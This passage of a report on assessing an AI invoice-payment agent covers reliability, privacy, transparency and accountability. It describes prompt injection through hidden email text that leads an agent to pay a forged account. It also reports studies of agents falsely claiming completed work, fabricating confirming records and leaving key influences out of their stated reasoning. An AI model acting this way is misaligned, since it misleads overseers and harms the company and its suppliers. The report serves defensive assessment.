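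After a model update, the 300 runs are evidence only about the old version. The company can run both versions on the same invoices and compare the results invoice by invoice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find tasks on which an agent has become less consistent. An unchanged average can hide such losses. Behaviour can also drift without an announced update. *GardenBench* (2026) checks for this by giving models the same prompts every day, and a complete run costs less than 50 dollars.

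### Higher reliability means shorter tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also charts an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

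To find a horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. A simple curve of this type shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, and that the 50% horizon is 12 hours:

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 minutes |

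METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success is twelve hours, but the slope is an assumption and the last row is an extrapolation. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there is no data at 95% or 99% success, the levels that would matter to a business. Even the 50% estimate is uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

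Shortening a task may also help less than the table suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A company that split a half-hour job into five-minute pieces might therefore gain little reliability on each piece, and would need every piece to succeed.

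These are software tasks with clear, checkable results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they make agents look more capable than they are, because OpenAI's own figures for real research work show an 80% horizon growing far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The horizons also do not convert into an error rate for invoices, even though a clerk may need only a few minutes for each one.

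### Retries, self-checks and votes

If an agent fails 5% of the time and a second try fails independently, both tries fail only 0.25% of the time. Retrying helps this much only if something notices the first failure, the first attempt did no damage, and the failure was due to chance. If the agent always misreads a particular invoice, retrying won't help. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 of the 507 office tasks on all 20 tries. If each try had failed independently at the model's average rate, 20 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion tasks.

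Agents often fail to notice their own errors. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% the agent had changed the database and then finished as if the task had succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On the airline tasks, keeping only the answers with the highest ratings was no better for most models than picking answers at random, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. The agents could see their whole trace when they rated their confidence, so an early misreading could easily have distorted the rating too. A second model that receives the original invoice without the first model's answer would be a better check.

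How much voting reduces errors depends on how often the agents are wrong about the same cases. Suppose three agents each misread 5% of invoices, and the company pays the amount that at least two report. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 0.7% of invoices. If a poor scan makes all three fail together on 2% of invoices, and their other errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 2.3%. Adding more agents that fail on the same scans would not bring this rate below 2%.

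Agents built on different models probably share fewer errors, but they still read the same scan. Letting them discuss a case doesn't reliably help. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judge whether simulated customers' replies had a basis in the task, and debate the cases where they disagreed. The final verdicts matched the human reviewers' verdicts in 94 of 120 cases, compared with 96 for Claude Opus 5 alone.

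Votes are more useful for detecting errors than for choosing an answer. Two agents that misread an amount independently will usually arrive at different wrong numbers. If the company pays only when all three agents agree and otherwise calls a clerk, most independent errors will cause a delay rather than a wrong payment, but errors that all three share will still cause wrong payments.

### Checking the result

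Ordinary software can check a result without knowing how the agent reached it. The company could require that:

- the lines of the invoice, as the model read them, add up to the total;
- the payment equals the total of the order;
- every email ends the day as paid, queried or waiting for a clerk;
- the payments in the bank statement match those in the company's accounts.

The second check is a stricter form of the amount rule. If the payment service applies it, the company doesn't need 30,000 clean runs to support the claim. The third check finds invoices the agent skipped, as long as the count of emails comes from the mail server, not the agent. The first check is weaker because both sides of the comparison come from the model. It catches a single misread digit but not a consistent set of invented figures.

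Such checks also stop errors from accumulating. In the 20-step example, suppose software caught every wrong step and let the agent retry it once. If errors on the retry were independent of errors on the first try, the success rate would rise from 90% to about 99.95%. Few tasks allow a perfect check at every step, but even one check before the payment prevents an earlier mistake from causing a loss.

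The benchmark by Li and colleagues could detect every wrong result because its designers knew what the final database should contain. The company doesn't know the right answer, so it can only check whether its records agree with one another. If a supplier has two open orders for 1,450 euros each, the agent may charge an invoice to the wrong one and still pass all four checks. The right supplier still gets the right amount, and the company finds the mistake when the amount rule blocks the second invoice, because the accounts show that invoice's order as already paid.

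## Privacy: limit what the agent can read, keep and pass on

An agent that pays every invoice correctly can still tell one supplier what the company pays another, and no payment rule would prevent this. An assessor needs to check separately what data the agent can access, what it stores, and what it discloses to whom, because an agent that erases its memory every night can still send out bank details during the day.

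### Why a list of secrets is not enough

Whether an agent should disclose data depends on the setting as well as the type of data. A supplier's bank details belong in a payment order but not in an email to its competitor, so a list of data types that the agent must never disclose can't account for both cases. Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect a physician to see but not a bank's loan officer.

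*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five elements that describe a disclosure under this theory. The table applies them to a case where a supplier asks when the company will pay its invoice.

| Element | In this case |
|---|---|
| Data subject | The printer supplier |
| Data type | The date of its next payment |
| Sender | The company, through its agent |
| Recipient | The printer supplier |
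| Transmission principle (the condition for passing the data on) | The supplier asked about its own invoice |

Changing any one element can change whether sharing the information is acceptable, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *PrivacyLens*. In their example, an agent helping John write to his manager mentions that John is talking to other employers, which it learned from his calendar. The same remark would be acceptable if the agent had learned this from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended.

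This makes fixed rules hard to write. If the printer supplier had sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company, the rule "Tell only the supplier about its payments" would stop the agent from telling the finance company the payment date, which it would have good reason to ask about. Adding an exception would require someone to verify the sale, and each further exception would bring another fact to check.

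People also disagree about the norms. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a human annotator review 157 items that their software had classified as private. The annotator agreed on 94.3% of them but would have shared some of a guest's preferences with hotel staff so that they could offer better service. A filter had already removed any items on which three simulated people with different attitudes to privacy disagreed, so everyday cases probably contain more disputes.

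### What the agent can reach

Data minimisation avoids some of these judgements by keeping data away from the agent. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) defines it for agents as using sensitive information only when the task requires it. An agent may use someone's social security number to file a tax return but not to order groceries. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) criticises the AgentDAM benchmark for counting any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. That is a fair objection to using minimisation as a test of disclosure, but it matters less for a test of access, since the company has to set the agent's access before it knows where the data might go.

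The invoice company can minimise data by narrowing its tools. Once the payment tool looks up the account itself, the model no longer needs the account number, so the supplier lookup can leave it out. The harness can also grant a task-scoped permission, which covers only the current task and then expires. While the agent handles an email from the printer supplier, its lookups would return only that supplier's records. A hidden instruction to send out the whole register would fail, because the agent could not read the other suppliers' records.

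Telling the model to use only what it needs is a much weaker protection. In *GapLeak* (2026), agents that lacked a piece of information looked for it in sources they could reach but were not authorised to use. Manipulated websites then got the agents to disclose what they had gathered. Instructions to apply least privilege prevented only some of these disclosures and reduced the number of tasks completed. *GapLeak* presents this as a limitation of data minimisation itself. It is a strong objection to minimising data by instruction, but it hardly applies to a tool that cannot return another supplier's record.

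When nobody can list the necessary data in advance, a second model can select it for each task, as in the research system AirGapAgent. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried a simple GPT-4o filter of this kind and found the results unsatisfactory. The invoice company can choose the fields by hand, as with its payment rules.

Narrow tools also limit what the model provider receives. If the company rents its model over the internet, every record that the agent reads goes to the provider as part of the context. The company can restrict by contract what the provider does with that text, but it must rely on the provider to comply.

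### Two questions from one supplier

Suppose the printer supplier asks when the company will pay its invoice, and then asks when the company will pay the toner supplier. The agent should answer only the first question. Confidentiality labels, which CaMeL and FIDES also use, let ordinary software tell the two cases apart. Each record carries a list of those who may read it, and a message that draws on several records may go only to people on all the lists:

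```
readers(message) = readers(record 1) ∩ readers(record 2) ∩ ...
send(message, r)  ⇒  r ∈ readers(message)
```

| | Its own payment | The toner supplier's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Record used | Printer supplier's order | Toner supplier's order |
| Permitted readers | Company, printer supplier | Company, toner supplier |
| Recipient of the reply | Printer supplier | Printer supplier |
| Result | The email goes out | The monitor blocks the email |

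If the model reads both orders before it writes a reply, only the company may read that reply, so the printer supplier doesn't even learn its own payment date. The company can avoid this by filtering the records before the model sees them. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes such a filter for documents labelled by customer. In one test, a document contains an instruction to reveal another customer's password. The filter removes that customer's line before the model writes its answer, so the model never receives the password.

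Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the agent should reply only to the address in the supplier register. A refusal can also reveal information, because "We cannot discuss the toner supplier's payments" may confirm that the toner firm is a supplier. The agent should therefore give the same answer about every other firm, including those the company has never dealt with.

One label for a whole record may also be too coarse. The printer supplier's record might contain a clerk's note that the supplier seems to overcharge. If the label lets the supplier read the record, the agent may pass on the note, so the company needs a label for each field. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) describes a related failure, in which data needed for one step end up in tools or free-text fields that don't need them. The invoice agent could copy the clerk's note into the payment reference, where the bank and the supplier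 would see it. The payment tool can prevent this by writing the reference itself.

Once these details are settled, the company can record the claim "No supplier receives another supplier's records" as enforced, provided the labels are right and the monitor checks every outgoing channel. But the labels contain only the norms someone has written down, so the finance company that bought the printer supplier's invoices gets no answer until a person adds it to the list.

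### Leaks without an attacker

If the agent writes its replies freely and no labels restrict them, privacy depends on the model's judgement. Several research groups have tested this judgement without an attacker. They give an agent an ordinary task and access to data that includes something the recipient should not see, then check what the agent sends.

| Test | Design | Leaked by default | Leaked with a privacy instruction |
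|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | 493 cases in which the model writes the final message or post | GPT-4: 26.4% | 24.5% |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025 | 246 tasks on working copies of three websites | GPT-4o: 36.2% | 8.5% |
| Fu and colleagues, 2026 | 125 simulated office tasks that mix necessary and sensitive material | GPT-5: 27.8% | 21.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | 936 tasks across 11 applications | 12 agents: 32.5% to 94.4% | Not tested |

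Each row shows the effect of the privacy instruction within one test. The rows are not comparable because the tests use different tasks and different definitions of a leak.

In the 2024 test, the instruction prevented leaks in only about nine of the 493 cases, which could be due to chance. Lack of knowledge does not explain the leaks, because GPT-4 answered correctly 98% of the time when Shao and colleagues asked it directly whether each disclosure was acceptable. A model's good score on privacy questions is therefore poor evidence of how an agent built on it will behave.

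The large improvement in the 2025 test partly reflects its design. The instruction included worked examples and named the same categories of sensitive data that the researchers had used to build the tasks. Most of the improvement came from one kind of task, writing posts for a discussion site. The number of these 96 tasks in which at least one tested model leaked sensitive data fell from 89 to 18. For the other 150 tasks, it fell only from 73 to 55. The instruction also lowered GPT-4o's task success from 45.5% to 41.5%.

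Fu and colleagues found a larger loss of useful information. With the privacy instruction, GPT-5 passed on 81% of the necessary information, down from 93%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models they tested, 15.8%, but it conveyed only 53% of what the recipient needed. A leakage rate on its own therefore favours agents that say little. The wording of the request also affects leakage. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when the simulated user listed helpful sources without checking them for sensitive content.

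Guo and colleagues tested the newest models. In one case, a recruiter asked for an update on job applicants to send to the hiring manager, written in the wording of the source documents. The agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, included a note about an applicant's criminal record. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leakage rate, 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework had the highest. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to invite excessive detail and kept only those that had already made another agent leak.

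Comparisons between the agents are more useful to a buyer. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, 11 points more than in Claude Code. Over five runs, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 points higher than in a single run. Agents protected obvious secrets better than incidental ones, leaking 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences. The invoice agent might likewise withhold an account number but mention another supplier's discount.

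The company should therefore test its own harness with emails such as "Please explain fully why our payment is late", running each one several times. It can plant an invented remark in each supplier's record and search the outgoing mail for that remark. A text search finds exact copies, but a person or a second model has to look for paraphrases.

### What the agent keeps

The invoice agent needs very little memory. It can start each email with an empty context because the payment service keeps the day's total. If the company still lets it store notes about suppliers, the agent could record that a contact at the printer supplier is on sick leave.

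*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures of agent memory, including recalling one user's health data in another user's session. The invoice agent would fail in the same way if it mentioned the sick leave to the toner supplier. An instruction to keep the notes apart works only if the model follows it. If the harness instead keeps a separate store for each supplier and opens only the one that matches the current email, the notes cannot mix, and the company can record the separation as enforced.

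Qi and colleagues recommend that agent memory also have access controls and expiry rules for sensitive data. The harness could delete every note after 30 days, which limits how much an intruder could find. But deleting a note does not delete everything derived from it. If the contact asks the company to erase the information about the sick leave, copies may remain in several places:

| Copy | Who can delete it |
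|---|---|
| A summary that the model wrote from the note | The company, if it recorded where the summary came from |
| An entry in the memory's search index | The company |
| The trace of the original run | The company, or the vendor that hosts the traces |
| A backup | The company or its hosting provider, often only when the backup expires |
| The model provider's logs | The provider |
| An email that mentioned it | The recipient |

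A deleted note comes back if the harness rebuilds the agent's memory from old traces that contain it. If the company has trained a model on those traces, the model may have memorised the note, and deleting the traces would not remove it from the model. The company can look for surviving copies by storing an invented note, deleting it and searching every system it controls. This can reveal a forgotten copy but cannot show that none exists elsewhere. The company also needs to keep some of these records to investigate wrong payments, a conflict that belongs under accountability.

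### Encryption, confidential computing and differential privacy

Vendors often support a privacy claim by naming one of three techniques. Each gives a real guarantee, but against a different threat.

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, assuming the method is sound and the key stays secret. It protects supplier records on a stolen disk or crossing a network. The agent has to read the records to do its work, so the company's software decrypts them first. If the agent sends an encrypted email to the wrong supplier, that supplier can still read it, though nobody else can.

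Confidential computing protects data during processing by running the software in a closed-off area of memory that the operating system and the cloud operator cannot read. The processor can also issue a signed report of which software is running there, which the company can check before sending any data. This guarantee depends on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. Even with perfect hardware, an agent inside the protected area can email one supplier's details to another.

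Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person or firm from a result computed over many. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one supplier's records, and let M be the procedure that computes the result, usually by adding random noise. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible results:

```
P(M(D) ∈ S)  ≤  e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)
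```

With ε = 0.1, including or changing one supplier's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A mathematical proof can establish this for a given procedure, assuming the software implements it correctly and the company limits how many results it releases. The technique would suit a published average of how late the company pays its suppliers. It cannot help the agent answer "When will you pay us?", because a useful answer has to depend on that supplier's record.

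None of the three techniques takes into account why a recipient wants the information or what the data subject expects, so none can determine whether a disclosure by an authorised agent is appropriate. A vendor's use of encryption, for example, is not evidence that its agent avoids wrong disclosures.

### Findings for the invoice agent

If the company adopts the measures above, its assessment of privacy could look like this:

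| Part of privacy | What secures it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other suppliers' records | Lookups limited to the supplier in the current email | Enforced |
| Disclosure of one supplier's records to another | Labels on each field and a check in the email tool | Enforced, if the labels are right |
| Unsuitable remarks in free-text replies | The model's judgement | Measured |
| Separation of suppliers' notes | One memory store per supplier | Enforced |
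| Deletion of the company's own copies | Timed deletion in every listed system | Enforced, if the list is complete |
| Deletion of the provider's copies | A contract with the provider | Delegated |
| Requests that no rule covers | A clerk | Delegated |

The company could also remove the model's judgement from routine replies. The email tool would accept only a choice of standard messages and fill in the date and amount from the sender's own order. The agent would have no free text in which to leak anything. But a supplier that wants to know why its payment is late would have to wait for a clerk.

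## Transparency: check what traces and stated reasoning reveal

Suppose the company has not yet added the account rule, and the agent pays a forged invoice for printer parts. The invoice lists account 93, while the register lists account 07. Hidden text in the email claims that the register is out of date. Just before requesting the payment, the model wrote "details verified". A vendor who calls this agent transparent could mean any of three things:

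| What the vendor offers | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A record of actions | The agent looked up the supplier, then requested a payment to account 93 | The harness |
| Written reasoning | "Details verified" | The model |
| An explanation | The agent ignored the register because the hidden text called it out of date | Evidence about causes |

The harness can record every tool call and result without the model's help, so the company can classify the record as enforced if nobody can alter it. The model generates its stated reasoning like any other text, and nothing forces it to mention what influenced the payment. Al-Refai and colleagues likewise distinguish testable explanations from narratives that merely rationalise an outcome.

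### Checking "details verified"

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a simple statement by an agent contains several claims, each of which can fail independently. Here, the claims are that the agent looked up the right supplier, that the register returned an account, and that this account matched the one on the invoice. The company can test them by comparing records:

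| Records | What they might show | Is "details verified" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the trace | No supplier lookup before the payment | No, the model had no registered account to compare |
| Lookup result and payment request | The register returned 07, and the agent requested a payment to 93 | No, at least not for the account |
| Payment request and bank statement | The agent requested a payment to 07, and the bank paid 93 | Possibly, and the fault arose after the request |
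| Lookup result and the register's change history | The register returned 93 because someone had changed the entry last week | Possibly, and the fault is in the register |

The last two answers are only "possibly" because any comparison took place inside the model, so the trace can show that the model had both account numbers in its context but not that it compared them. In the second case, the model might also have meant the amount, which did match the order.

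*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent claiming to have verified something state what it checked and where. The company could require the model to write "account 93 matches the result of call 3", which the harness could reject because call 3 returned 07. But if software is comparing the two numbers anyway, the company might as well run the comparison in the payment service.

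The same paper cites a study in which researchers injected faults into agents' tools. The agents reported the fault in 91% of trials when a tool returned an obvious error, but in 59% when it returned a believable wrong value. The invoice agent might therefore report a failed lookup but accept a false account number.

### How often agents misreport their work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and report how they had done it, then used software to check the tool records for which files the agents had read. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent's context. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it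 didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. Software counted the unread files, but a language model classified what each report claimed. The split between reports that falsely claimed a complete review and reports that didn't mention the unread files is therefore less certain than the count of unread files.

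Reports from real work also contain many such claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from developers' sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one case, an agent had changed the code as it said, but it was wrong that the fix ensured certain database tables existed, because its code had discarded every instruction that would have created them.

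Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares a report with the preceding trace. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The invoice company could use such a detector to choose which runs a clerk reviews, but its measured performance would not guarantee that each verdict is correct.

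The records must also be independent of the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent announced a flight booking it had never confirmed, then created two calendar entries marked "confirmed". Anyone who checked the calendar would have found the agent's own claim repeated. For the same reason, the invoice agent's confirmation email is poor evidence of a payment, and the company should check the bank statement.

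An honest statement can also look false when it is checked against a record from a different time. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) checked emails between simulated vending businesses, each run by an agent, against the simulator's log. They excluded claims about an agent's cash balance during the day, because the balance kept changing and comparing it with a single logged value made too many honest statements look false. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it compared an old payment with today's register.

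### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A trace can show that a model read hidden text, but not that the text changed the model's decision. Researchers test for such influence by changing the input and comparing the results.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied by type of hint, with 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer and 79.4% for an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key.

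These percentages depend heavily on the test. A second method of classifying the same reasoning gave 82.6% overall. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39% for the same model in 2025, and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible model update and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A buyer therefore can't take a rate from one of these tests as the probability that an invoice agent will mention a misleading email. But in all of them, models often left out something that changed their answer.

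Hints about exam answers are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned influences on seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It compared the models' decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other.

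The loan experiment provides evidence about causes that readers couldn't get from the reasoning alone. It doesn't explain every decision, because a 3.7-point effect leaves most decisions unchanged. The method also relies on a language model to edit the applications, and an edit may change more than the researchers intended.

The invoice company can investigate its wrong payment in a similar way, by replaying the run 50 times with the original email and 50 times without the hidden text, using a dummy payment tool. If the agent pays account 93 in 40 of the first 50 runs and in none of the others, the hidden text is very likely a cause. If it pays account 93 equally often in both groups, the agent probably trusts whatever account an invoice lists, and removing hidden text from emails will not help. A small difference between the groups could easily be chance. For example, if only three of the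 100 runs went wrong, all three would fall in the first group by chance about one time in eight. The company can run this test only if the harness saved the full context and the provider still offers the same version of the model.

### Whether the reasoning drives the action

Written reasoning that leaves out an influence can still affect what the agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked agents to move files without touching locked ones. The system sometimes announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether it was now on or off, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of the small model Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

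Filler text of the same length did not produce this benefit. The agent also followed inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, even though its own history contradicted it. The content of the reasoning therefore influenced the action. The experiment covered only two small models and one task, so larger models that can do more without writing it down may behave differently.

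*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested whether poker-playing agents' stated decisions followed from their reasoning, and whether their actions matched those decisions. The actions differed from the stated decisions in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, but the stated decisions did not always follow from the reasoning. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a betting rule and then misapplied it in 13.9% of decisions. An explicit instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced this to 6.8%.

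The invoice agent could fail in the same way by writing that the accounts must match, noting 07 and 93, and then deciding to pay. A reviewer could spot that contradiction but not an influence that the reasoning leaves out. Automated reviews can also raise false alarms. When Wang used a program to infer the agents' decisions from free text, it reported mismatches of 22% to 26%, largely because it picked out options the agents had considered instead of the one they chose. Requiring the decision on a labelled line removed most of these false alarms.

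### Why readable reasoning is still useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can help detect misbehaviour even if it is incomplete. One reason is that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. The other is that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. For instance, agents that fall for a prompt injection sometimes write that they are transferring money because a website told them to.

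Such a sentence is a good reason to stop a payment, but its absence is weak evidence that the payment is safe. Comparing two account numbers takes little reasoning, so the model can decide to pay account 93 without writing anything revealing. The first of the two reasons applies better to an agent planning a complicated fraud than to one that skips a simple check.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both. However, a fluent justification can meet both standards and still omit what changed the decision, as in the loan experiment. The paper presents its method as a complement to tests with models that try to evade detection.

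Monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning, may also decline. Korbak and colleagues identify several possible causes:

- Training that rewards only correct results may let the reasoning drift away from readable language.
- Training that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable may make it a less accurate guide to how the model reached its decision.
- Training on final answers may have a similar effect, because the same parts of the model can produce both the reasoning and the answer.
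- New architectures may let models do more of their reasoning without writing text.

They also warn that showing reasoning to users could pressure developers to make it look safe, which would reduce its value as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a "High" rating for ReAct covers

Al-Refai and colleagues rate ReAct agents High for transparency because a reviewer can see their reasoning and actions. The rating is reasonable for the record of actions, but the harness produces that record whether or not the agent uses ReAct. The record also does not help customers who cannot see it.

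For the written reasoning, the rating establishes only that the text exists. The text's accuracy depends on the model, and in Young's tests it ranged from under 40% to almost 90% on the same questions. The ReAct loop's saved steps make a run easier to replay, but the loop provides no evidence about what caused the agent's actions. An assessor of the invoice agent should therefore replace the single rating with three findings: the record is enforced, the accuracy of the reasoning is measured if the company has tested it, and the explanation of the agent's actions is unaddressed until someone runs an experiment.

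### Reasoning that the company cannot read

Some products show less than a ReAct trace does. The table compares the possibilities.

| Arrangement | What the company can read | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | All the text the model wrote | The same |
| Summarised reasoning | A shorter text that may omit the important sentence | The full text |
| Hidden reasoning | The final answer and the tool calls | The full text |
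| Reasoning in internal states | No text for that part of the reasoning | No text either |
| Agents that exchange internal states | No readable message between the agents | No readable message either |

Young's experiment suggests how much a reader loses when a provider hides the reasoning: a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of cases. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. A simpler explanation is that a short answer to an exam question rarely lists its sources. Either way, the invoice agent's hidden reasoning might mention the claim that the register is out of date, while the clerk sees only "details verified".

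When a provider hides or summarises a model's reasoning, an investigator can still ask for the full text, but reasoning in internal states leaves no such text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes a design in which a model passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. This can save a lot of computing power, so developers have a commercial reason to use it. OpenAI uses the method in part of GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers say they limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

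If a checking agent passed its approval of the invoice to the paying agent as internal states, nobody could read that message either. Al-Refai and colleagues mention research that analyses the internal states of several agents for signs of deception. But such methods are hard to scale and often need access that a company renting its models doesn't have. The company could instead require the checking agent to pass the invoice number, supplier number and amount in separate fields, which the harness records. The company could then compare those fields with the register and the payment, even if it couldn't read the agents' reasoning.

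## Accountability: tie each action to an identity, an authorisation and a record

Suppose the invoice agent pays a fraudster 4,800 euros, and the harness has recorded every field correctly. The trace shows what the agent requested, but an auditor will also ask which program sent the request, who had authorised it, and whether anyone has edited the trace since. Software can secure this information, but who must answer for the payment and who bears the loss depend on contracts, job descriptions and the law. Al-Refai and colleagues' definition of accountability covers both tamper-evident logs and versioned policies, which engineers can build, and "clear responsibility boundaries", which people have to agree on.

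### Giving the agent its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's login. The payment service then records every payment as the employee's, including those the agent made. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute NIST, warns that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that nobody can later deny an action they took or authorised. A fixed API key (a password for software) has a similar weakness, since anyone who copies the key can use it.

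NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The invoice company could do this with existing standards:

1. An administrator registers the agent under its own name, with an owner in the finance department.
2. When the harness starts, an identity service checks which program is running and on which machine. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, has an implementation called SPIRE that supports this check.
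3. The harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The identity service issues a certificate that links the public key to the agent's name for one hour.
4. The harness uses the certificate to get an access token from the company's authorisation server. The token works only at the payment service and expires after five minutes.
5. The harness signs each payment request with the private key, and the payment service checks the signature and the token before it pays.

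OAuth, the usual standard for access tokens, has an extension called DPoP that ties a token to a private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log file cannot use it without the key. DPoP signs the address of a request but not its content, so for a payment the harness should also sign the amount and the account number. The model never receives the private key and so cannot reveal it, but it can still produce a wrong payment request, which the harness will then sign.

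### Passing on part of an authority

The certificate identifies the agent but does not authorise it to do anything. That authority has to come from a person who may spend the company's money. Suppose the finance manager authorises the invoice agent, which hands the last step to a payment sub-agent:

| Holder | Permitted actions | Largest payment | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Everything in the finance system | 50,000 euros | As long as she has the job |
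| Invoice agent | The five tools | 2,000 euros without further approval | One day |
| Payment sub-agent | Pay one order | 1,450 euros | Two minutes |

At each handover, the authorisation server signs a token that contains the new limits. Tripathi and colleagues give rules for such handovers, which in simplified form are:

```
tools(task)      =  tools(caller) ∩ tools(sub-agent)
budget(task)     ≤  budget(caller)
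approvals(task)  ⊇  approvals(caller)
```

The sub-agent may be able to edit supplier records when it works for the purchasing department, but it cannot do so here because the invoice agent has no such tool to pass on. The sub-agent also inherits every approval requirement that applies to the invoice agent, so a delegated payment still needs a code. These rules work only if the system has already identified each party, which is the purpose of the certificates.

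The token can also record the chain of delegation. Attribit ID's *Security leaders* describes a draft OAuth extension in which an "act" field identifies the agent acting for the user. The payment log could then show that the sub-agent paid on behalf of the invoice agent and the manager, instead of listing the manager as the payer. NIST also points to Rich Authorization Requests, which allow a token to specify a particular payment instead of payments in general, and Transaction Tokens, which carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls. The limits still hold only if the authorisation server refuses requests for wider tokens and the payment service checks every token it receives.

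Stopping the invoice agent does not automatically cancel the tokens it has passed on. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* therefore advises companies to revoke an agent's credentials as well as stop the program. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga.

### What a valid signature leaves open

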